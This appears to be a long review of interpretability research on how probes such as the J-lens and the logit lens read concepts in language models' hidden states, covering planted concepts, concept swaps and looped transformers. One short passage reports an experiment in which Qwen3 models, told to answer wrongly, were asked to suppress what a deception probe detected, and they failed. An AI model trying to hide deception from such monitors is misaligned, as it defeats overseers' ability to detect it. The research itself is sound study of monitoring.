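An independent replication on Gemma 3 27B added prompts that never mentioned the concept. It combined 50 concepts with 50 sentences, which gave 2,500 replies for each of the two instructions, "think" and "don't think". The model changed the sentence in 712 of the "think" replies, mostly by working the concept in, and the researcher left these pairs out of the analysis. It changed the sentence in only four of the "don't think" replies, each time because the sentence contained the forbidden concept. For example, when the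 concept was "snow", it replaced "covered with snow" with "covered with white".

The replication measured the remaining replies in three ways. The effect had the same direction in all three, but its size differed. With concept vectors, the gap between "think" and "don't think" was small compared with the usual spread of readings for unrelated words. SAE latents for the concept fired under "think" and almost never under "don't think", but the researcher checked only a few by hand and gave no overall figures.

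The third measure used a natural language autoencoder, a trained model that describes a single hidden state in prose. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned the concept. The test covered only eight concepts and 16 sentences. *Verbalizable Representations* points out that such models can invent details, but invention would not explain why references to the concept appeared almost only after the instruction to think about it.

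The concept was strongest at tokens such as "the" and "of", where it could have been the next word. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the", although the sentence continued with "sunset". The secret words in the Taboo models also peaked at "a" and "the". This suggests that the probes partly detect possible next words that later layers suppress, which is closer to ordinary text prediction than the phrase "silent thought" implies.

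Another replication covered 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the concept above baseline under "think", and the gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the layers. The gap showed no clear trend with size, but each family has too few models to rule one out. The Gemma readings were usable only after the researchers subtracted the average hidden state, because a few very large entries otherwise dominated the comparison.

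They also tested Lindsey's suggestion that the concept fades before the output in some models because a capable model's high confidence in its next token may obscure everything else. In most cases, the logit lens showed that confidence in the next token became high before the concept faded. But across concepts, confidence and fading were significantly related in only two models, so confidence alone probably doesn't explain the fading.

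A model that can control one concept can't necessarily hide others. The same researchers told two Qwen3 models to deliberately answer certain questions wrongly, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries) to detect deception. They then told the models to suppress what the probe was detecting. The models kept giving wrong answers, and any drop in the probe's scores below their usual level was within noise.

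### Fruit, sums and line lengths

Anthropic's researchers repeated the instructed-thinking experiment with the J-lens, which doesn't need a concept vector for each word. Besides categories such as citrus fruits, they used two tasks that required working out a result. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting while evaluating 3² − 2. At the token "ook", the J-lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and "seven" later still. Neither number appears in the prompt as a word or a digit.

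In the other test, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage it was reading. At the end of a 40-character line, the middle layers showed "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. The unprompted line-breaking test had shown that these numbers appear only when the task calls for them.

The researchers then ran many trials of each kind under different instructions. For the category and arithmetic tasks, they counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. This gives the target many chances to appear, but trials without an instruction gave it the same chances, and almost none were positive. With the "think about" instruction, a substantial share of trials were positive. The "ignore" instruction, which described the target as irrelevant, produced a much lower rate that was still above zero.

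The rate under "think about" also tended to rise with model size. This is consistent with the 14-model replication, which measured the gap between two instructions on a concept vector. A word can become more likely to top a J-lens list in larger models without that gap changing.

### Thought or echo?

All the instructions in these experiments name or describe what the model should think about. A probe that finds "orange" after an instruction about citrus fruits may therefore be detecting only information that attention has carried forward from the prompt.

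*Verbalizable Representations* provides strong evidence for this objection. In a further test, the prompt mentioned the target without telling the model to do anything with it. On the category and arithmetic tasks, the mention alone put the target at the top of the J-lens list on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on the target had only a small additional effect. "Do not think about" left the target at about the same level as mentioning it. Only the "ignore" wording pushed it clearly below that level, and it did so in every model.

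A simple mechanism could produce these differences. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) always carry a little information forward from earlier words. An instruction to think about a word may tag that word or the upcoming sentence as worth attending to, so that these heads carry more. Models need a similar mechanism to write about a topic when a user asks them to. The replication on open models is consistent with this explanation, since a model with 0.3 billion parameters could have such a simple mechanism, while deliberate control of thought seems less plausible in a model that small.

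But an echo of the prompt can't explain "nine" and "seven", because the model has to square three to get "nine" and then subtract two to get "seven". It also has to count to get "forty", since the prompt contains the line but not its length. These are the best cases for the J-lens because the experimenter knows the right answer and the lens shows a word that the model could only have worked out.

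This answers the claim that the lens only repeats the prompt. It doesn't show that the model calculated deliberately or at the position where the lens was applied. On the arithmetic task, merely mentioning the sum worked nearly as well as telling the model to focus on it, so the model may solve a simple sum whenever one appears. It may also have computed the answer while processing the prompt. Attention at each layer copies from the same depth at earlier positions, so if "nine" appeared in an earlier layer than "seven" at those positions, copying would produce the same order at "ook".

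An experiment with two silent tasks gives some evidence that a calculation differs from a word held in mind. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, the two concepts appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. When it had to think about citrus fruits and solve a sum, they appeared together much less often than chance would predict. If one was in the J-lens's top ten at a token, the other was there too in only 9 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent in a shuffled control. The answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the reply in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only task, but in 72 per cent when there was a second task.

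If attention simply copied the answer forward like any other word, it would not be obvious why the answer tends not to appear at the same tokens as the fruit. The researchers conclude that an ongoing computation keeps other content out of the tokens it occupies. That is plausible, but the result shows only which words appear together, and the lens may have trouble displaying two kinds of content at once.

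The J-lens can give a strong reading for a property that the model's underlying representation of the text barely reflects. Anthropic's researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They used the J-lens to measure the presence of the word "python", and a separate probe to check whether the rest of the hidden state looked as it does for real Python code. Across four such tests, each with 24 texts, the instruction typically raised the J-lens reading for the relevant word by several standard deviations. It hardly moved the separate probe, which shifted by three to six standard deviations for texts that really had the property.

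### Planted concepts

Researchers can introduce a concept without naming it in the prompt by adding it directly to the model's hidden states, as Anthropic's researchers did with "lightning". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer open model. They added a concept's direction to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The words of the first exchange were fixed in advance, so the model could detect the injection only through the information stored from those earlier positions.

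Planting a concept raised the probability of the model answering "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, planting a concept raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal before the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese equivalent. The difference between planted and unplanted runs appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent in planted runs. The signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

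The cause of the drop is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list several possibilities but don't test them. Training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, claims to have them may be rare in the text it learned from, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

Control experiments tested whether planting a concept simply makes the model say "yes" more often. Answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the answer about injected thoughts. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the answer about injected thoughts. Some of the signal could therefore come from a general disturbance that affects uncertain answers most.

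To find out whether the model also had information about the concept itself, they gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had planted. They measured the result as *mutual information*, which is the average amount that the model's choice $Y$ reveals about the planted concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the model's choices and the planted concepts is zero if they are unrelated, and $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits if every choice is right. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits at layer 62, slightly more than the information gained by narrowing nine equally likely options to three. The model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

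In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that noticing a planted concept and naming it are separate abilities. They planted 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, 53.9 per cent of Qwen's coherent replies reported detecting something, but no more than 13.9 per cent named the right concept at any layer. Neither model reported a detection in trials where nothing had been planted (30 trials for one model and 50 for the other).

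The wrong answers had little to do with the planted concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it. The timing of Qwen's guesses also suggests that the wrong ones did not come from partial access. They came about 12 words into the reply, while correct guesses came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer.

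Lederman and Mahowald also tried planting the concept only until the model began to reply. Qwen detected the intervention about as often as before, but its replies mentioned the right concept much less often when the concept was planted in the later layers. They propose that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that the planted direction then gradually pushes its text towards the right word.

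Their logit-lens readings agree with the earlier ones. Even when the two models denied noticing anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value in the middle layers, then fell in the late layers. Planting a concept lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no", so a general preference for "yes" doesn't explain the rise. The replies are weaker evidence, because at one setting, in 29 per cent of coherent replies, Qwen also claimed to feel as if it had hands, though it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that.

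The two studies disagree about what the successful identifications mean. Lederman and Mahowald object that a planted concept may remain in the hidden states and affect the choice from the list without the model recognising that anyone planted it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their test can't rule this out. The test does rule out a simple bias towards saying the concept's name, because the model had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list.

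Their results on how detection and identification relate are mixed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but the two larger models they tested showed no significant link. Under the prompt that gave the best identification (1.66 bits), the middle layers held usable information about which concept was present, but the model's yes-or-no answers about whether one was present were at chance.

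## Does the model use the concepts a probe shows, and does it use others the probe misses?

When a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" may appear in the word list because the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. Or the model may get 8 directly from "legs" and "spins webs", and represent "spider" only because the word often occurs near the others, without using it to reach the answer. The word list would look the same in both cases. A probe reading shows that the hidden state is correlated with the concept, but not that anything later depends on it.

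Changing a concept inside the model can test whether the model uses it. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the internal concept "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, as expected if the model was using the concept. Otherwise, the answer should have stayed at 8.

The J-lens has a small advantage over most probes here because its matrix records effects. But those effects are averaged over unrelated texts, so they don't show that the model used "spider" to count legs in this prompt.

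### Swapping two words inside the hidden state

The researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchange one concept for another with a short calculation. They take the J-lens direction of the word they want to remove, $v_s$, and of the word they want to put in, $v_t$, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. For a hidden state $h$, they compute

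$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Multiplying $h$ by $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that together come closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these amounts, and multiplying the difference between the swapped and original amounts by $V$ gives the change to the hidden state. Any part of $h$ that the two directions can't account for stays the same.

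In a made-up example, the hidden state is $h=(3.6,\,0.8,\,5)$, the direction for "spider" is $(1,0,0)$ and the direction for "ant" is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. The state then contains 3 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and something unrelated in the third number. The swap changes this to 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives $(2.8,\,2.4,\,5)$ and leaves the third number unchanged. Because the two directions overlap, a plain inner product would have put "ant" at 2.8 before the swap, while the pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and gives 1.

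The researchers make this change at every token position across a band of middle layers, and the rest of the network runs as usual. If they changed only one layer, later layers could rebuild "spider" from the words of the prompt. A swap can also fail because the state contains little of either word, so exchanging them changes almost nothing.

### One swap, several answers

The spider example alone could be luck, so the more convincing experiment applies one swap to several questions. The researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. They then swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. If the swap had only pushed the model towards one particular word, the model would have given that word whatever the question.

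The swap doesn't always work. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Most failures were cases where the original word had a low cosine with the hidden state before the change. Countries had the highest readings and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. So a strong reading is some evidence that the model uses the direction. The number words are harder to interpret, because the model may handle small numbers outside the directions the lens can read, or it may store them in directions that don't match their tokens.

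Swaps also work on words that the model has not yet read or written. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

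In another test, the prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A. It also stated whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, with instructions to repeat or switch its choice accordingly. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these two plans reversed the model's choice in both directions. The prompt named both plans, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens, so the lens was not just repeating words from the prompt.

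On 50 factual prompts with one unspoken step, swapping that step put the matching new answer first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. J-lens directions redirected the answer substantially more often than logit-lens or tuned-lens directions did. On the multi-step prompts, removing a J-lens direction also changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence. A lens can therefore show the right word even when its direction for that word only roughly matches the one the model computes with.

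### Did the swap bring in the answer directly?

A swap could also succeed without the model working anything out. If the direction for "France" partly overlaps with the direction for "Paris", swapping the country may directly change the capital the model names. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris without first identifying France.

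If that were so, swapping the answer should work at the same depth as swapping the country. But Anthropic's researchers found that swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. Nanda accepts this as good evidence that Claude computes the intermediate step first and uses it.

Nanda's own replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did not reproduce this. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as expected if his objection is right. He suspects that the facts were too easy, since he had to use questions that a weaker model could answer without writing out its reasoning. The lens results replicated for the multilingual test and for one about misspelled words, and the swap results also replicated for the multilingual test. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because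 of experimenter error or the model's lower ability.

The strongest causal evidence on unspoken steps therefore comes from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Earlier work by Li and colleagues, cited in *Verbalizable Representations*, gives it some support. They used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in two-step questions, then redirected the answer by changing the directions they had decoded.

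### Which part of a concept does the work?

These swaps show that J-lens directions can affect an answer, but not whether the model also represents the same concept in other directions that work just as well. To test this, Anthropic's researchers split concepts into the part a J-lens can express and the part it can't.

The dividing line is the J-space, which contains only non-negative sums of a few J-lens directions, at most $k$. Without that limit, and with negative weights allowed, the sums could probably reproduce any hidden state, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has entries. The J-space contains only some hidden states, and its shape is a collection of many narrow cones, one for each choice of $k$ words, rather than a flat slice through the space of hidden states.

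A concept vector $c$, made in the same way as Lindsey's, then splits into two parts:

$$c=c_J+c_{\text{rest}},\qquad \text{share}=\frac{\|c_J\|^2}{\|c\|^2}$$

Here $c_J$ is the closest match to the vector using 16 J-lens directions, and the share is the fraction of the vector's variance that $c_J$ explains. The median share was only 6 to 7 per cent.

In the first experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers used either the J-lens directions or one of the two parts of the concept vectors to swap the item for another, and checked whether the new item became one of the model's five most likely words. A second experiment used 90 two-step questions, and the swapped concept was a step that doesn't appear in the model's output. For these questions, the researchers built the concept vector from prompts that implied the concept in different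 ways, and the J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Named item: new item in the top five | Unspoken step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests one explanation for why changing the remainder had any effect. The change might cause later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. The researchers blocked this by holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer. The effect then disappeared in the first experiment and almost disappeared in the second.

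This is strong evidence that a small part of a concept's representation has most of the influence on what the model reports and infers, but there are three reasons not to read the table too literally. In the first experiment, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling enlarged the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59 per cent therefore measures the effect of these directions at equal strength, not their contribution in normal use.

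Holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept in place, so the later layers receive the old concept from the J-space and the new one from the remainder. The result shows which concept prevails when the two conflict. The remainder might have more influence if the J-space did not hold a conflicting concept.

The third problem is that the evidence is partly circular. In a second invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that a lens defined by its effects on the output will pick out directions with large effects. This makes the first experiment's result less surprising, because the model was about to say the concept. The circularity matters less for the second experiment, where the model used the concept to reach a different word.

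### Words that appear without being used

Even a J-lens direction can be present without affecting the model's output. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, where the word lists showed "Spanish" for every task, the researchers inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage switched languages. Claude still answered "Yes" after they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Across eight such passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers to questions about the language, but it had little effect on whether the model spotted the sentence in a different language or on how it continued the text. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model may still have drawn on the passage itself.

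The same word can do different jobs at different depths, helping the model say it in some layers and avoid saying it in others. In a test prompted by the commentary of neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked it to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. When they removed it from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name France nearly as well, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often when asked for a different country.

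The J-lens can even list words that the model has no specific reason to represent. After the model read only "shark" at the start of a list, its J-lens words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the researchers used 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readings after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any comma. Probably the model represents the category and the lens shows it as a collection of its members. Dehaene and Naccache similarly suggest that the roughly 25 J-lens directions active at once may be facets of one object or scene.

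### Correct adjectives without "adjective"

The lens also misses some concepts. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked for that word. The model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readings anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The same thing happened with verb tense. The model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readings only when they asked when the events took place.

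In each case the model chose a word that fit the grammar, so it used the information. Whether a label for that information entered the J-space depended on the question.

In the line-length experiment, the model was asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, with the number spelled out. It answered "F" for a line of 46 characters, and numbers appeared at more positions in the readings than when it was asked for the count itself. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "S". When the model only had to continue the text, the same swap did not move the line break. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was evidently keeping track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the readings, so the swap had little to exchange.

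Most of the variance in the hidden states is outside the lens's reach, as the J-space never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of it. Anthropic's researchers also found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder latents aligned with the J-space. Many of the others were related to syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

Variance measures how much the numbers change, and the split experiments found most of the effect on the answer in a small share of the variance. The 90 per cent that the lens misses is therefore not a measure of how much it misses of what matters. Some of that 90 per cent may do nothing, but the grammar and line-length cases show that the model uses some of it.

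### What fails when researchers suppress the J-space

A broader test removed the strongest J-lens directions, regardless of which concepts they represented. At every token position, Anthropic's researchers found the ten most active directions and deleted the hidden state's component along each. Light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers. The researchers left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, since removing those would obviously change the text.

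Even the heavy version hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, judge the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, pick the odd one out, find an answer within a passage or answer multiple-choice questions.

The model did much worse on two-step factual questions, with its score falling from nearly perfect to almost zero under heavy suppression. It also fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and open trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. A model may need the J-space less to recognise a fact than to produce one.

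The model's performance on school mathematics problems was much more robust when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps replacing information the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

In ordinary text, removing the directions had the largest effect on predictions that depended on something the passage implied but didn't state, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote plausible text, but its guesses were more generic. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results that suggest something similar. When the first word of a sequence determined the last, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word if other words separated the two, but not if they were adjacent.

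A task's failure in this test is more informative than its survival. The researchers removed ten directions at a time, while about 25 were typically active, and they spared likely output words, so a task that survives may still use J-space content they left in place. Nanda adds that removing a J-lens direction probably deletes only part of a concept, because the direction is an approximation. He also expects errors in the direction to matter more for interventions than for reading, since changing the state along an inaccurate direction changes other things too.

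### Concepts that no token names

Each entry in the J-lens's vocabulary is a single token, which makes long words hard to find and also breaks up phrases. "Prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in material that a model reads) appears as separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the person reading the list has to combine. Nanda expects a similar problem with numbers. Many models split "22" into two digits, but a model that computes 22 as an intermediate step probably has a direction for the whole number.

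The lens can miss how concepts relate to each other. The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be on the list without showing which belongs to which. Butlin and colleagues give the example of a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. A model might represent these differently, but the lens would show "dog" for both. They propose treating the J-space as an approximation to a hypothetical "W-space", the full set of representations that the model can use flexibly. Some of the J-space may not belong in the W-space, since many tokens are punctuation or alternative spellings, and some of the W-space may have no token.

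Anthropic's researchers found some direct evidence of a gap between the concepts the probe shows and those the model uses. They measured how strongly each layer's small network amplifies different directions. In the early part of the middle layers, these networks amplified the sparse-autoencoder latents closest to the J-space more strongly than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that those latents are closer to what the model uses.

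Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found another example by chance. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and their J-lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence" after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or poetry. When they pushed the hidden states away from the directions for these phrases, the model misunderstood the text more often. It normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the intervention it praised the nutritional value of eggs.

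These results are preliminary. Changing a single position did not work, simply removing the directions had little effect, and the push may have damaged the model in other ways. If the results hold up, they give a concrete example of the vocabulary problem. An English-language model might well have the same concept, but its J-lens would have no single word for it.

### What a missing word is worth

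The J-lens gives no meaningful words in roughly the first third of the network, and it isn't obvious whether the model or the lens is the reason. In an experiment that bears on both possibilities, Anthropic's researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors. Without using the J-lens, they measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the states for the two pure inputs. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38 per cent depth, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

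The J-lens also starts to work well at that depth, so something probably changes in the model there. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind because their theory of the human brain predicts an all-or-nothing selection. (Their commentary and the one by Butlin and colleagues also discuss whether such similarities bear on consciousness, which remains unresolved.) The states in the early layers followed the blend closely, so they contained information about both countries, even though the J-lens ranked neither country highly in the very first layers.

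A word's presence is therefore more informative than its absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lens shows a concept in 60 per cent of the cases where the model uses it and in 5 per cent of the cases where it doesn't, and that the model is equally likely to use the concept or not. Seeing the word then raises the probability that the model uses the concept from 50 to 92 per cent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 30 per cent.

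Nobody has measured the rates of misses and false positives across the range of tasks an inspector would care about. Nanda expects both misses and many false positives, and would use the J-lens mainly to generate hypotheses. Swapping one concept for another can then test a hypothesis. If the reading of "France" were accidental, swapping in another country would be unlikely to change the capital, the language and the continent all to the right new values.

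It is much harder to test whether the model uses a concept when the lens doesn't show its word. Asking the model about the concept may bring it into the J-space, as happened with "adjective" and the line lengths, so finding it there afterwards doesn't show that it was there before. Swapping a direction that is barely present changes little, whether the model ignores the concept or stores it in a form the lens can't read.

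## How do concept probabilities change when the same layers are applied again and again?

Because a looped model reuses its layers, a researcher can plot a word's score at the same layer from loop to loop. Some changes in the score reflect what the model is computing, but others come from the model's training or from the lens.

### Digits after three layers, "friendships" after the fourth

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn. They gave it sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to reply with the answer alone, so it had to do any working in its hidden states. The model ran its four shared layers 16 times. After every layer, the researchers decoded the state at the last token of the prompt with the logit lens and again with the coda lens:

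$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s)))\big)$$

Here $C$ stands for the two closing layers alone, without the unembedding.

On the first 100 sums, the rank of the token that the model eventually predicted swung up and down once per loop. With the logit lens, the token mostly ranked high after the first three layers and fell far down the list after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked high only after the fourth.

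The words on the lists changed just as abruptly. In one case, the logit lens decoded the state after the first layer as mostly digits, while the coda lens decoded the same state as "answer", "answers" and "clarification". After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", and the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2.

The coda lens behaves this way because, when Huginn runs normally, the closing layers only ever receive the fourth layer's output, so that is the only output in a format they have learned to read. Applied there, the coda lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped after that loop, so it is hardly a probe. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks so different because it has to work as input for both the next loop and the closing layers.

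A plot of all the layers in order would therefore show the answer appearing and vanishing 16 times, even if the model never lost it. Formats still change within each loop, but a researcher can avoid this problem by following one layer at a time, with a lens that suits that layer. Such repeating patterns may be common in looped models, since *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) mentions another analysis that found their hidden states moving in cycles.

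### Does 6 come before 7?

A model that computes 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should reach 6 before 7. To test for this order, Lu and colleagues picked 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn solved correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They tracked both digits with the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth.

On average, both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer ranked higher than the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues find little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though they don't rule it out. They also report that the two digits swap ranks at around loop 6 in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the average. They tentatively suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer.

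The test also has a weak control, because the researchers compared both digits with the word "the". After the fourth layer, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were digits, so any digit would probably have scored higher than "the". To find out whether 6 appeared as an intermediate result, we would need to compare it with digits that play no part in the sum.

The model's scores are consistent with the conclusion. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K mathematics problems without writing out its steps, it solved 3.1 per cent with four loops and 4.9 per cent with 32, with no further gain up to 256 loops. With written steps, it solved between 25 and 38 per cent, depending on the scoring. Most of the large gain from looping that Geiping and colleagues reported on these problems therefore seems to need written steps as well.

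A smaller project on the same model, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026), gives more encouraging results. In this 30-hour research sprint, von Busch decoded Huginn's predictions after each of 32 loops. For 732 + 359, the third digit of the answer changed from a wrong 0 to the correct 9 between loops 22 and 23, and the probability of 9 then kept rising. With only 16 loops, the model would have written 0. In a logic puzzle about whether a dog called Elf is herbivorous, the probability of "False" also grew over the loops until it dominated.

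The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't conflict. Lu and colleagues tested whether an intermediate result appears before the answer, while von Busch tracked the answer itself. His curves show that more loops can improve a prediction, but a prediction can improve without passing through any recognisable step. For example, the wrong digit, 0, doesn't correspond to any obvious stage of the sum. If the model had added the tens without carrying, the coda lens would have shown 8. These are also single examples, so they don't show how often answers improve in this way.

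### A separate lens for every loop

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked whether looped models have what Anthropic calls a global workspace, a set of concepts in the middle layers that the model can report and use for many purposes. They applied the J-lens to Huginn with 16 loops and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers, for comparison.

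They first treated each looped model as one very deep ordinary model. Ouro had 192 layers by this count, because layer 10 in loop 1 and layer 10 in loop 3 counted as different layers even though they have the same weights. They fitted the lens by Anthropic's method and connected every layer to the end of the last loop. This lens showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops.

The concepts turned out to be there, but the lens couldn't carry them that far. The more layers a small change passes through, the more its effect depends on the particular prompt, so the average over many prompts shrinks towards zero, just as +0.8 and −0.8 cancelled out in the earlier "spider" example. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a family of lenses with nearer targets:

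$$J_{v\to t}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

For Ouro, $v$ is a layer and $t$ is the end of the loop that contains it. The loop end is a natural target because training has made the state there suitable for the unembedding.

Something besides distance also limited the lens in Ouro. Wang and Reid gave the models the text "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and tracked "Italy", which the text never mentions. In Qwen, the lens could carry "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it could carry the word from the middle of a loop to the end of that loop, but not from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, although separate readings found "Italy" in both places. The Ouro map that failed still preserved the whole state better, by general measures, than the Qwen map that worked.

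Wang and Reid conclude that the loop boundary destroys the concept and that the next loop derives it again. The claim that the concept is destroyed is too strong. Ouro doesn't receive its input a second time, so all of loop 3's information about the riddle has to pass through the hidden states at the end of loop 2. Either "Italy" passes through in a form that an averaged linear map can't capture, or only the clues pass through and loop 3 derives the answer again. The lens alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

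Looping makes the lenses less work to fit. In Huginn, a lens fitted for one loop can be reused for the others, because Wang and Reid found that two lenses fitted independently for different loops were almost identical when they compared layers at the same distance from the target (a cosine of 0.9991). In Ouro the match was looser, with an average cosine of 0.885.

### Ouro finds "Italy" in loop 2, and Huginn keeps finding "Tokyo"

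In each of Ouro's loops, the researchers could read more concepts in the middle layers, roughly 24 to 40, than in the other layers, though the difference was moderate. In loop 4, on a prompt about the largest land animal, each middle layer had about 22 readings of the words they tracked, compared with 17 in each of the other layers.

The number of loops a concept took to appear or stabilize depended on the question. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first by the end of loop 1. For the boot riddle, the middle layers of loop 1 showed only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and "Italy" appeared in loop 2. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 showed "eighty", but the answer didn't stabilize in the middle layers until loop 4.

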